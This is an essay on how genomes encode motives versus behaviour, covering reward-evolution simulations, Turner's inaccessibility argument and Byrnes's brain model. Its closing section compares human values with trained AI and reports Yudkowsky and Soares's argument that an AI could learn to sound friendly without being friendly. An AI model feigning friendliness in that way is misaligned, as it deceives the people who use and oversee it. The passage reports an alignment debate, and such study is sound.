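Ackley and Littman reported that populations with both learning and evolution outlived the rest, but gave no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials of each kind. Each trial ended when every agent had died or after 2,000 steps.

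| Agents | Mean length of trial, in steps | Trials that reached 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 9% |
| Neither (fixed weights) | 905 | 3% |
| Random walk | 864 | 3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2% |

Populations that combined learning with inheritance lasted longest, but inherited motives account for little of their lead. Agents in the learning-only trials did not inherit their parents' networks, so selection could not improve their evaluation weights. These populations still lasted 109 steps longer than those with fixed weights, and inheritance added only another 61. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced both networks with short lists of if-then rules, inheritance added 128 steps beyond learning alone, so the benefit of inheritance depends partly on how genes encode actions and evaluations.

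Over longer periods, Ackley and Littman saw the evaluation genes deteriorate. In *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents*, Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues quote Ackley and Littman's explanation that a well-adapted action network "apparently shielded" a maladapted evaluation network from selection. Once agents were born able to evade carnivores, they no longer had to learn how, so mutations could damage the genes that would have guided that learning without shortening the agents' lives. Similarly, if every chick hatched with a reliable pecking reflex, a mutation that removed the pleasure of eating grain might do no harm. Selection acts on motives only through the behavior they produce, so a genome can contain a motive that no longer fits the animal's inborn behavior. Trials of 2,000 steps are too short to test whether this decay is typical.

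### The hungry-thirsty world

Ackley and Littman let motives evolve without defining which would be best. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) defined the best reward function as the one that leads a learning agent to the highest fitness, whether or not the reward resembles fitness. They chose a measure of fitness and searched for that function.

Their agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid that barriers divide into four rooms. Throughout each lifetime, one corner has food and another has water, but which corners these are varies between lifetimes. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink. Eating relieves its hunger for one step. Drinking relieves its thirst, which then has a 10 percent chance of returning at each step. A thirsty agent cannot eat. Fitness is the number of steps in a 75,000-step lifetime in which the agent is not hungry, so drinking does not directly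 increase it.

The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard method that stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + 0.99 × max Q(s′, b)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over all actions b available in s′, and α sets the speed of learning. Estimates for rewarding states gradually raise the estimates for the states that lead to them, so the agent learns a route to the reward.

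The reward could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so four numbers specified it. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 combinations, with values from −1 to 1. The best was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the reward difference that matters most is between being hungry and thirsty and being only hungry. Thirst lowers the hungry agent's reward by 0.04 per step. A reward based on fitness would treat both states alike, because thirst is not part of the fitness measure. Yet every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and some rewards made relief from thirst so attractive that agents drank too much and ate too little.

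With this reward, agents learned to go back and forth between food and water, wherever these were. If the four numbers are the genome, then the genome encodes the fact that drinking is worthwhile, which is true in every version of the world. The agents learned the locations, which were valid for only one lifetime.

### Why the best reward is not fitness

Singh and colleagues define the optimal reward r* for an agent as

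r* = the r in R that maximizes the average of F(h)

where R is the set of reward functions the agent could have, h is the history of a lifetime spent learning from r, and F is fitness. The average is over the environments the agent might be born into. Because R includes a reward that copies fitness, the optimal reward can never do worse than that one.

Rewarding an agent for intermediate goals works better than rewarding it only for fitness when the agent has limits. Given unlimited time, an unchanging world and adequate senses, an agent rewarded only for fitness would eventually learn the fittest behavior. Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. People who fully understood cause and effect would do best to care only about their number of descendants, but people without that understanding benefit from valuing intermediate things such as food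 and sex.

The agent's main limit in the hungry-thirsty world is time. A fitness-based reward gives no immediate feedback for drinking, so the agent has to discover the benefit through the meals that follow, whereas a penalty for thirst makes the benefit immediate. Part of the best reward compensates for how Q-learning works and has little to do with what is good for the agent. Rewards that gave a positive value for relieved hunger and exactly zero otherwise did very poorly. The agent's estimates all start near zero, so a small penalty for hunger makes actions it has tried look worse than those it has not, which encourages exploration.

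Singh and colleagues later tested an agent with limited senses and memory. It searches three dead-end corridors for a worm that it cannot detect until it reaches the worm's square. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The agent plans its moves with a model of the world, but the model does not include where the agent has just looked.

| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
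|---|---|
| Eating only (fitness) | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Best found | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating usually got stuck, because its model predicted food where it had eaten before. The best reward weighted eating at 0.147 and actions the agent had not recently taken in the same situation at 0.989. The preference for such actions resembles curiosity, and it made the agent search the corridors systematically. Without the weight on eating, though, the agent would have had no reason to eat the worms it found. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue more generally in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-chosen internal rewards can improve the performance of limited agents.

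A third experiment produced something like play. The agent had to open a box and eat the prey inside on the next step, before it escaped. In one version, the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward usually penalized hunger by 0.05 per step, but by only 0.01 while a box was half open. Agents with this reward therefore practiced finding and opening boxes while they were still empty, and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward only started to learn the connection between boxes and food then.

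Learning from a reward can also lower an agent's fitness. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) simulated a population whose members decided when to reproduce. When the reward was based on energy, the agents lost interest in mating as they learned, presumably because mating didn't increase their energy. Adding a reward for the act of mating solved the problem. The experimenters supplied that reward, so the result shows why evolution might favor such a reward but doesn't show that evolution would find it.

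### The size of a reward and a policy

In the hungry-thirsty world, specifying a motive takes far less information than specifying a behavior. The agent can be in any of 36 cells, hungry or not, and thirsty or not, which makes 36 × 2 × 2 = 144 states. A policy table lists one of six actions for each state. Each choice takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, so the table takes about 372 bits. Picking one of the 3,240 reward functions takes log₂ 3,240, or about 12 bits.

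| What the genome lists | Entries | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 3,240 reward functions | 4 numbers | 12 |
| A reward function at 32 bits per number | 4 numbers | 128 |
| A policy for one arrangement of food and water | 144 actions | 372 |
| A policy for each of the 12 arrangements | 1,728 actions | about 4,470 |

The gap widens as the world grows. On a 60 × 60 grid, the policy table would have 14,400 entries and take about 37,000 bits. The reward would still be four numbers because it doesn't depend on location, although the best values might change.

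This comparison is biased toward the reward because the policy table is uncompressed. A decoder with a built-in route planner could generate the whole policy from the positions of food and water. There are 12 ways to place them, so the genome would need 3.6 bits, fewer than the 12 bits for the reward. The reward also relies on a powerful decoder, consisting of the learning algorithm and a lifetime in the world. Singh and colleagues chose the best learning rate and exploration rate separately for each reward function, and the 12 bits do not include these settings.

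More importantly, the reward works in all 12 arrangements, while the short policy works in only one. No genome could specify the right short policy in advance, because the positions of food and water are set separately for each lifetime. A genome could instead specify a complex policy that searches for food and remembers where it was, but this would amount to building in a form of learning.

Encoding motivation does not always take less space than encoding behavior. In the rebuilt version of Ackley and Littman's world, the evaluation network still has half as many weights as the action network (28 versus 56). One of the genomes that Damoulas and colleagues evolved used a network of 42 weights to compute the reward for a single drive with ten levels, while a policy for that drive would need only ten entries, one action for each level. A reward takes less space when it can leave out most of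 the details that good behavior depends on. In the hungry-thirsty world it can leave out location, but with a single drive of ten levels there is almost nothing to leave out.

### Learning time and changing environments

Encoding a reward instead of behavior takes less space in the genome, but the animal then has to learn more from experience. In the hungry-thirsty world, it starts with four reward numbers and learns 144 × 6 = 864 action values. *Learning and evolution* points out that an individual's senses supply a huge amount of information during its lifetime, but that this information indicates only very indirectly how well the individual is doing. Evolution may be able to turn some of it into signals the animal can learn from, as an inherited reward function does.

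Learning from an inherited reward takes time and can be dangerous. A lifetime of 75,000 steps gives the agent an average of 87 tries at each action in each state. Unlike a real chick, the agent also cannot starve during that time. A chick with the pecking reflex can eat right away, while one that inherits only the reward has to come across grain by chance before the reward helps. Zador's argument that selection favors skill at birth applies here. An animal can avoid much of the delay by inheriting both a rough policy and a reward to refine it.

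Encoding rewards in the genome has an advantage over encoding the values of actions when the right actions change but the right outcomes do not. Damoulas and colleagues tested this with simulated animals that had to keep one or two internal drives at a target level. Each action raised a drive, lowered it or left it alone. Some genomes specified a reward for each change in a drive, and the animal used these rewards to learn what to do. Others specified the values of the actions directly, and the animal did not learn.

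In a stable world with one drive, genomes that encoded rewards and genomes that encoded action values could both produce perfect behavior. Damoulas and colleagues then reversed the effects of the actions in every generation, so actions that had helped parents harmed their offspring. Animals with inherited rewards could still reach perfect scores, because raising a depleted drive was still good and each generation learned how to do it. Animals with inherited action values had low, unstable scores. Even when the reversals came only every 600 generations, fitness dropped suddenly each time.

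However, Damoulas and colleagues measured fitness only after at least 10,000 cycles of learning, so mistakes made during learning did not lower the animals' fitness. They also changed only the part of the world that the reward did not specify. If they had changed the healthy level of the drive instead, an inherited reward for the old level would have trained every animal toward the wrong target. The thirst penalty in the hungry-thirsty world has the same weakness. If thirst no longer prevented eating, the penalty would still send agents to the water needlessly, and more learning would only make them better at getting there.

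### A bottleneck for rewards

The more recent *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) also combines learning with evolving rewards, using reinforcement learning agents and a simplified evolutionary process in a simulated world. It contrasts this approach with the usual one of writing the reward function by hand, which works well for clear goals such as getting the highest score in a game.

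Shuvaev and colleagues put network weights through a measured bottleneck, but the experiments with evaluation genes, the hungry-thirsty world and changing drives did not do the same with a reward function. Singh and colleagues came closest, without intending to. They compared rewards with one adjustable number (a positive value for relieved hunger and zero otherwise), two numbers (one for relieved hunger and one for everything else) and four numbers. The best two-number reward gave higher fitness than the best one-number reward, and the best four-number reward gave higher fitness still. But the four-number rewards could also respond to thirst, so the improvement came at least partly from what the extra numbers described.

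A direct test would compare genomes that encode a reward function with genomes of the same size in bits that encode a policy, and measure fitness at several genome sizes after different amounts of learning. The policy genomes would probably be fitter at birth in a familiar world, but the reward genomes would probably be fitter in a variable world after enough learning. The experiment would show how much learning a reward genome needs to outperform a policy genome of the same size, and whether that amount changes as the genomes shrink.

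Such a test would also have to count the information needed to detect the conditions the reward depends on. Singh and colleagues gave their agents ready-made signals for hunger, thirst and a half-open box, and the four numbers only assigned values to combinations of such signals. An animal's genome can plausibly encode a sensor for sugar or dehydration, but it is much harder to see how it could attach a reward to something the animal recognizes only after learning, such as a friend's approval. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes addresses this problem in his account of innate drives.

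## Whether a genome can refer to concepts learned later

Newborn children have no concept of a friend or of approval. Neurons come to represent these things through experience, and they are probably different neurons in different children. To make a friend's approval rewarding, something has to connect those neurons to the brain's reward circuits. The inaccessibility argument, made by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner in 2022, is that a genome can almost never make such a connection directly.

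### Turner's argument

Turner begins with an artificial network. Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees and expect it to learn what trees are during training. They might hope to write a program in advance that reads off how many trees the trained network represents and rewards it accordingly. But they cannot predict which parts of the network will represent trees, or in what form, so they have nothing to connect the program to. Turner thinks the same is true of a genome and a brain:

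1. People learn concepts such as death, family and status during their lives, and these concepts probably form in the cortex.
2. The fine wiring of the cortex probably starts out random, so nothing fixes in advance which neurons will represent a concept. Even the broad area that processes language varies from person to person.
3. A genome can hard-wire a response only to neurons with a predictable role, such as those that carry signals from the retina.
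4. A genome therefore cannot hard-wire a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death and stays silent otherwise.

The same reasoning applies to thoughts about family, social status, seeking power or cheating on a partner. A genome could still specify simpler triggers, such as a crude detector for cute faces that takes its input from the retina and sets off a reward. Turner also accepts that genes influence what people value, but he thinks they do so through simple reward circuits, learning rules and the general layout of the brain.

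Turner presents three possibilities, at least one of which must be true, and favors the third. The genome may be able to refer to learned concepts in a way that engineers could copy when they design AI, it may be able to do so in a way that they cannot copy, or it may be unable to directly address the great majority of interesting mental events.

A genome might still be able to refer to learned concepts if they formed in predictable places relative to one another. Edge detectors might always form in one area, shape detectors in the next, and the concept of a person a certain distance beyond. Turner replies that people born blind develop dramatically different functional areas, so their concept of a person probably forms somewhere else. A circuit wired to the usual place would miss it, yet blind people still care about others. He concludes that no such circuit exists, or that it does little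 to make people care. The research he relies on concerns broad areas, so his claim about where the concept of a person forms is an inference. His argument also doesn't rule out several circuits doing the same job, perhaps one for faces and another for voices, with blindness disabling only one.

Turner considers genetic access to concepts unlikely but possible. He first put the chance that evolution had found a way at less than 4 percent, then raised his estimate to 8 percent and later lowered it to 3. He lowered it partly because of an objection the psychologist Daniel Lehrman made in the 1950s to calling a chick's pecking innate, since the movement can develop from earlier movements inside the egg. Lehrman's objection is a good reason to study how behavior develops, but it has little bearing on whether a genome can locate a concept.

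### An address problem

A label of 34 binary digits is enough to single out any neuron in the cortex, and the human genome has ample room for that. But no single label would pick out the neuron that represents a given learned concept in every person.

Suppose a region of the brain has 1,000 interchangeable neurons, and the concept of a friend ends up in neuron 412 in one child and neuron 87 in another. A genome with the instruction "connect neuron 412 to reward" would be right for about one child in a thousand. A longer genome could hold more such instructions, but the neuron number in each would still be arbitrary. Connecting all 1,000 neurons would reward every thought the region can represent. Even a genome large enough to fix every starting weight would not solve this problem, because children have different experiences, and some concepts, such as debt, exist only in some societies.

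A genome could get around this problem by specifying a procedure that finds the right neurons after they have taken on their role. Several of Turner's critics have proposed such a procedure.

### Crude detectors as teachers

In AI researcher Jacob Cannell's proposal, proxy matching, the genome specifies a simple detector that tends to be active at the same time as the concept it stands in for. During some stage of development, the detector trains a learned circuit, which then takes over. The detector can be crude, because it only has to pick out the right target from the alternatives the young animal is likely to meet.

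Cannell's main example is imprinting. A newly hatched chick follows large moving things that stay close to it, and in nature these are almost always its parents. Once it has learned what they look like, it follows only them. If a chick sees a person or a glider at the critical time, it will follow that instead, as expected if the innate detector responds to little more than size, movement and closeness. He gives a similar account of why people seldom feel sexual attraction to siblings. The innate cue is familiarity in childhood, so the inhibition fails for siblings who grew up apart.

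Turner replies that imprinting relies on things an animal can see, which he never thought were inaccessible to the genome. He asks what could detect a concept such as "this person is cheating me", and says that every candidate he has thought of seems implausible. Cannell suggests that complicated emotions build on simpler ones. In this account of jealousy, attraction first fixes attention on one person, and innate responses to smiles, laughter and eye contact then help identify signs that this person is attracted to someone else. This hypothesis has much less evidence behind it than imprinting does.

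Turner and Cannell also differ over what would count as a solution. Turner wants a mechanism that locates concepts reliably, while Cannell claims only that proxy matching works in a normal childhood. A mechanism that usually works can be enough for natural selection.

### Bodily signals and stored examples

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, objects that evolution built elaborate systems for controlling the body long before any animal had a cortex. Even organisms without neurons seek food and avoid danger. When the cortex evolved, it received signals from these older systems through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state, and learned to predict them. On this account, concepts that help predict fear become tied to fear as they form, so the genome does not need to encode a way to locate them afterward. Kulveit gives the example that merely thinking about a dangerous-looking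 person with a weapon sets off the body's fear response.

Turner agreed that he should have discussed these older systems, but he asked for evidence that they give the genome access to abstract concepts. The example shows that a learned concept can trigger an old reaction, but an ordinary learned association would also explain this. Kulveit's account works best for motives with a distinct bodily state, such as hunger, fear and sex, and is harder to apply to a sense of fairness.

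Another critic proposed identifying a concept by examples. The genome could store compressed descriptions of a few trees, and the mature brain could search for whichever neuron responds to them most strongly. A modest number of examples can narrow the search a great deal. If each unrelated neuron had an independent 50% chance of responding to each example, the expected number responding to all of 40 examples by accident would be only 10¹⁰/2⁴⁰, or about 0.009, in a cortex of 10¹⁰ neurons. But real neurons are not independent, and those that respond to leaves or to the color green would also respond to most trees.

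The same critic thought the genome might identify even death this way, as the thing that follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves others unable to act. Turner answered that the genome would first have to locate those concepts too. Quintin Pope, who worked with Turner on a theory of how values form, added that children often have to learn that death is bad. People could come to fear death simply because it would prevent everything else they want. The critic conceded that this might be true.

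It is also unclear how the brain would present stored examples to itself. An innate detector avoids this problem because the environment supplies the examples and the detector only has to label them as they occur.

### Heritable values

In *The heritability of human values*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued against Turner and Pope's theory that people learn their values from a few simple innate rewards. He pointed out that relatives resemble one another in their values partly because they share genes.

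In its simplest sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*, a trait is heritable if offspring resemble their parents in it more than they resemble random members of the population. Researchers usually express heritability as a ratio:

heritability = variation due to genetic differences ÷ total variation

In a flock of chicks that all get their grain from the same blue bowl, those that inherit a stronger reward for the taste of grain would learn to run to the bowl more eagerly. If nothing else affects their eagerness, its heritability is 100 percent, although no chick's genome contains anything about bowls. Conversely, genes determine how many fingers a human hand develops, but the number of fingers has low heritability if most of the variation comes from accidents.

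High heritability of values therefore does not show that a genome refers to them. Moore and Shenk (2016) argue in *The heritability fallacy* that heritability does not identify what causes a trait. Turkheimer (2024), in *What Does it Mean for Human Behavior to be Heritable?*, rejects the idea that a heritable characteristic is one programmed into the genes.

Miller also pointed out that the heritability of behavioral traits tends to rise as people grow up. He expected it to fall if genes set up a reward system before birth and experience determined the rest. Byrnes replied that people with similar innate rewards may need years to find the ways of living that suit them, so their resemblance would grow with age. Pope guessed that genes account for about half of the variation in values, so his theory does not require heritability to be low.

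Miller also argued that a genome can build a spine or a retina without scanning a finished one, so it should be able to build a value the same way. But a neuron in the cortex, unlike a cell in the retina, may not have the same role in everyone. Another commenter suggested a more relevant kind of genetic evidence, a gene whose only detectable effect is to change how people think about, say, seeking power. Such a gene would suggest that genes can influence individual concepts, though it would be hard to prove that it had no other effect.

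### Byrnes's two-part brain

Byrnes accepts that the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will hold a learned concept, but he has worked out in detail how innate drives could become attached to that concept. *"Learning from Scratch" in the Brain* (Byrnes, 2026) divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part makes up more than 90 percent of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. Its outputs are no more useful than chance until it has learned something. The steering part consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its circuits come largely from the genome. These circuits control reactions that have to work from birth and send rewards and other teaching signals to the learning part.

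The genome also provides the learning part's learning rules, its large-scale wiring and the learning speed of each region. But without learned content, the learning part cannot trigger an innate reaction. Byrnes uses this to explain why the brain processes vision twice. The visual cortex learns patterns, while the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure, has built-in detectors. A dark shape expanding overhead makes a mouse run because a brainstem detector connects directly to a brainstem escape circuit.

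An innate detector of this kind cannot explain why a person shudders on hearing that there is a spider behind them. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes that learned predictors make the connection. A predictor takes input from many neurons in the cortex and learns to anticipate one particular reaction of the steering part. A simple rule for this is

Δwᵢ = η(s − p)xᵢ

where xᵢ is the activity of input neuron i, wᵢ is the weight of its connection, and p is the predictor's output, the weighted sum of all its inputs. The teaching signal s is 1 when the innate reaction occurs and 0 when it does not, and η sets the speed of learning.

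Suppose neuron 412 represents spiders in one child. Each time the child sees a spider, the brainstem detector causes a jolt of fear, so s is 1 while neuron 412 is active. If η is 0.5 and no other input is active, the weight from neuron 412 grows from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.75 and 0.875. After that, the word "spider" can set off the fear without any spider in view, because it activates neuron 412, which drives the predictor. In a child whose neuron 87 represents spiders, the same rule strengthens the connection from neuron 87 instead. The genome has to specify only the general area the predictor's input comes from, its teaching signal and where its output goes, all of which have predictable locations.

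The rule would also strengthen connections from any unrelated thought that was active. Someone who was daydreaming about a singer when a spider appeared might learn to fear the singer. Byrnes suggests that the detector prevents this by forcing attention onto the spider, and that the predictor learns only while the person is attending to what they see.

This mechanism is close to proxy matching. Byrnes uses it to explain imprinting in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. In his account, a crude detector trains a "mommy" predictor between 13 and 16 hours after a gosling hatches, and the predictor then permanently stops learning. He adds that a theory can't just say that a learning algorithm will find the right concept, but must also explain where the algorithm gets the teaching signal it needs.

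The mechanism also weakens the conclusion of the inaccessibility argument. Turner said that a genome cannot specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person thinks about a certain thing. A trained spider predictor is close to such a circuit. It is imprecise and needs suitable experience, but its output goes to a place that the genome specified. The argument is still persuasive for concepts that no innate reaction reliably accompanies, and the disagreement is largely about how many important human concepts are like that.

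A friend's approval is a hard case. Byrnes proposes that innate responses to faces and voices train a predictor that fires whenever you think of another person. Its firing briefly shuts out signals from your own body, so any feeling your cortex represents then is probably the other person's. Another innate circuit makes it rewarding when someone you like feels pleasure. When a friend turns and makes eye contact, the friend is usually thinking about you, so the same circuit makes the friend's approval rewarding. Byrnes is confident about the detectors and predictors, but he calls his specific examples of social instincts speculative and oversimplified at best. The 2026 preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still presents the whole answer as a sketch.

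### Laughter

Byrnes chose laughter as an easier case and analyzed it in *A Theory of Laughter*. Many young animals practice fighting and fleeing through play, and they need signals that stop a play fight from turning into a real one. Dogs bow, and rats chirp at 50 kilohertz, too high for people to hear. Byrnes follows an older theory that human laughter began as such a signal. He suggests that a group of neurons in the hypothalamus or brainstem applies a short rule: laugh if there is some evidence of danger and, at the same time, stronger evidence of safety.

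| Situation | Evidence of danger | Evidence of safety | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend tickles you | some | stronger | laughter |
| An attacker grabs your neck | strong | weak | screaming |
| You tickle yourself | none, because you expect the touch | strong | none |
| A friend teases you | some, from mild embarrassment | stronger | laughter |

In tickling, the evidence of danger comes directly from touch. In teasing, it comes from learned concepts, which reach the steering part through predictors that have learned to associate certain thoughts with bodily alarm. Jokes can work this way too. In one that Byrnes analyzes, a hunter calls emergency services because his friend seems to have died. The operator tells him to make sure the man is dead, and he fires a shot. The listener switches between what "make sure" means in a medical emergency and what it means in hunting. Byrnes suggests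 that the medical meaning signals danger and the hunting meaning signals safety. Thoughts can change several times a second, but bodily arousal takes a second or two to fade, so the two signals overlap and the listener laughs. The genome needs no information about jokes or language for this to happen.

Rats play almost normally after surgeons remove their cortex, which gives some support to the division of labor. Byrnes could not find a study that recorded whether these rats also laugh. His rule is hard to test because "danger" and "safety" stand for internal signals that he has not identified, and he concedes that critics could accuse him of explaining away every exception. He has already dropped one condition, that the steering part must also detect a social situation, because combined with his later ideas about autism it falsely implied that autistic people should never laugh.

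No one has located the neurons that apply the rule, either. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, the scientist Adam Marblestone writes that researchers have found the circuits in experiments with tickled rats. Researchers have identified neurons associated with laughter in one part of the brainstem, but Byrnes thinks nobody has yet studied the group that determines when laughter occurs. In one study, destroying a small cluster in the hypothalamus reduced rodents' laughter more than tenfold. Other experiments suggest that this cluster controls defensive behavior, so it may only supply evidence of danger to the neurons that apply the rule.

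### Evidence for the steering part

Marblestone's essay supports Byrnes's model with evidence from several animals. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if those regions hold many specialized innate circuits while the cortex repeats a more general design. But the same regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which need specialized cells whether or not the regions train the cortex.

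Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the animals meet again. David Anderson's laboratory found another hypothalamic circuit that combines an animal's internal drive with social contact to control mating. These studies show that innate circuits can produce social motives in mice, but not how such a circuit could respond to a learned concept such as a colleague's respect.

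Songbirds come closer to that. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and then practices it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons, which carry reward signals, signal whether a note came out closer to the memorized song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The drive to copy is innate, but the reward depends on the particular song the bird learned. Marblestone interprets this as the work of a learned predictor like those in Byrnes's model, but the recordings do not establish that mechanism.

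Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a learning center called the mushroom body. Having so many separate teaching signals would suit a brain with many separate predictors. Marblestone himself describes the theory as "far from validated in its details" and thinks testing it would take large brain-mapping projects.

### Where Byrnes and Zador disagree

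Zador's and Byrnes's accounts agree about most of the behavior Zador describes, although his emphasis on innate wiring seems to contradict Byrnes's model, in which nine-tenths of the brain starts out useless. Byrnes expects animals to have many abilities at birth and attributes them to the steering part of the brain. A learned skill can also be innate in a broader sense. In Byrnes's example, a bird inherits a standard for what a good song sounds like and learns to produce one by trial and error. Members of the species would then sing alike, even though each had to practice. The burrows of deer mice could come from innate movements or from an inherited sense of what a finished burrow should be like.

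There is disagreement about whether the cortex has useful content before it learns. Byrnes complains that Zador discusses innateness for the brain as a whole and never considers that the cortex and the brainstem might differ greatly in how much is innate. If evolution gave the cortex something like the weights of a trained network, some concepts could begin in predictable places, and the second premise of Turner's argument would fail for them. One commenter suggested that people inherit a coarse model of the world that includes other humans, and that learning only refines it. An innate reward could then refer to the coarse concept of a human.

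The evidence is mixed. Byrnes cites researchers who conclude that the cortex does not control newborns' eye, face, head and limb movements. He also points to regions where the fine wiring appears random. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, and genetically identical flies differ in the wiring of the equivalent cells in the mushroom body. If chance determines which signals these cells combine, later stages have to learn what the combinations mean. On the other side, visual neurons in ferrets begin to respond most strongly to lines at particular angles before the eyes open. This selectivity does not come from seeing, but its development depends on neural activity, so Byrnes could count it as early learning. He could also count it as part of the architecture, since it does not by itself produce behavior.

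Experiments on infants are also hard to interpret. A three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds, and some learning may happen in the womb. Researchers have disputed for decades whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, because newborns also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. Byrnes is unsure how many neuroscientists share his view, and many evolutionary psychologists reject it.

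### What the encoding experiments can show

The genomic bottleneck experiments cannot settle whether a genome can refer to concepts learned later, because their design removes the problem of finding the neurons that will represent a concept. The neurons' labels are fixed before training begins, so hidden neuron 5 has the same role in every newborn network from one genome. In the CIFAR-10 task, the experimenters also assigned one output neuron to cats, so a genome could make cats rewarding with a single extra connection. HyperNEAT's fixed coordinates remove the problem in the same way.

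These experiments show that a compact genome can specify useful features in a network that has not yet learned anything. This makes a cortex with innate content more plausible, but it is not evidence that animals have one. Researchers could build on Shuvaev and colleagues' further training by generating several copies of a network from one genome, training each on different images, and checking whether individual hidden neurons kept their roles. The more the roles shifted, the less useful a fixed connection from one of those neurons to a reward would be.

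A model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, which Marblestone describes, deals with the addressing problem more directly. An innate detector picks out events in which one object makes another move, and the system labels the likely cause as a hand. Once the system can recognize hands, it learns to tell where a person is looking by assuming that people look toward hands. A simple innate detector thus leads, in two steps, to the concept of gaze direction, which it could not detect itself.

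A fuller test would give each network new random weights at birth and compare three genomes of equal size. One would connect a fixed hidden neuron to reward, another would connect only a crude detector to reward, and the third would use the detector to train a predictor of reward. After the networks had learned, the experimenters would present the rewarded object without the cue that the detector needs. The fixed connection should do no better than chance, and the detector alone should not respond. If the predictor still produced a reward, the genome would have attached a motive to a learned concept without specifying which neurons represent it. Repeating the test with smaller genomes and more abstract concepts would show how much information each such motive requires and when a crude detector can no longer train the predictor adequately.

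## What the experiments imply for comparing human values with trained AI

Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, including the copies in their relatives. Biologists call success at this inclusive genetic fitness. Few people make it their goal, and many use contraception. Some AI safety researchers take this as a warning that an AI system may also end up with goals its developers did not intend. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope thinks the comparison fails. His argument, together with Turner's claim about the genome, has four steps:

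1. The human genome is too small to write values into the connections of the brain.
2. Evolution therefore shaped human values only through innate rewards, learning rules and the brain's architecture.
3. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every parameter of an AI system in response to feedback on its behavior.
4. The human departure from genetic fitness is therefore weak evidence about the goals of trained AI.

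In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope (2023) compares the genome to an AI's training code, because each sets up a learning process. The brain's connections correspond to the AI's weights, because each stores what that process has learned. Gradient descent changes the weights directly, whereas natural selection changes the genome and has little direct effect on the connections, since most of what an animal learns dies with it.

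Pope adds that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not favor reward circuits that made people value it. He compares this to trying to steer a plane to a particular airport by shaping its fuselage before takeoff. An AI, however, will presumably have a concept of human values while it is still being trained. He also thinks people who eat ice cream come to want more of it simply because innate circuits reward sugar and fat. He concludes that AI developers should avoid rewarding bad actions. He admits that this is not easy, because they often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they do not know.

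### The case that the difference makes AI more dangerous

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that evolution had to work through a narrow bottleneck and gradient descent does not. But they think this makes AI less likely to share human values. They argue that our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and that genes that build genuine friends are "a simple hack" for producing that appearance. Evolution made some people care about honesty partly because it "can't encode complete guides to lying". Gradient descent can store huge numbers of conversational patterns, so an AI could learn to sound friendly without being friendly, much as a person can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

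Pope uses evolution's indirect control to explain why people do not pursue genetic fitness, while Yudkowsky and Soares think the bottleneck helps explain why people can be kind. The bottleneck can be only part of the explanation, because other animals have small genomes too, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that lions routinely kill other lions' cubs. They accept that human kindness also depended on how our ancestors lived, and doubt that evolution would produce it again if it started over from something like a jellyfish.

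In the interview Pope was answering, Yudkowsky said that natural selection "has a much narrower information bottleneck" and finds simpler solutions. Pope replied that he saw no reason to expect simpler results from evolution than from gradient descent if both trained the same network. He thinks the more important difference is that evolution optimized a learning process, while gradient descent optimizes what has been learned. So his conclusion does not depend on how small the genome is.

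### Whether values could fit in the genome

The encoding experiments undercut the claim that the genome is too small to specify innate behavior and motivation. It is too small to specify arbitrary wiring, but very small genomes in the experiments specified both working networks and useful rewards. The DNA that evolution has preserved across mammals could hold about 10,000 genomes the size of the largest MNIST genome. Most of that DNA serves other functions, but 1 percent of it could still hold about 100 of them.

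It is harder to say which values have a short description. A reward for sweetness has one, but a list of every situation in which a lie would hurt a friend would be long. "Feel bad when someone you like is in pain" is short, but only if the brain already has signals for liking someone and for that person's pain. The main obstacle is therefore that the genome cannot access concepts the brain learns, and a larger genome would not change this.

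A genome can plausibly wire in a motive directly when the signals the motive depends on have predictable locations. That covers hunger, pain and perhaps a crude response to faces. More abstract values would need learning, possibly with innate detectors providing the training signal.

### Innate behavior alongside innate rewards

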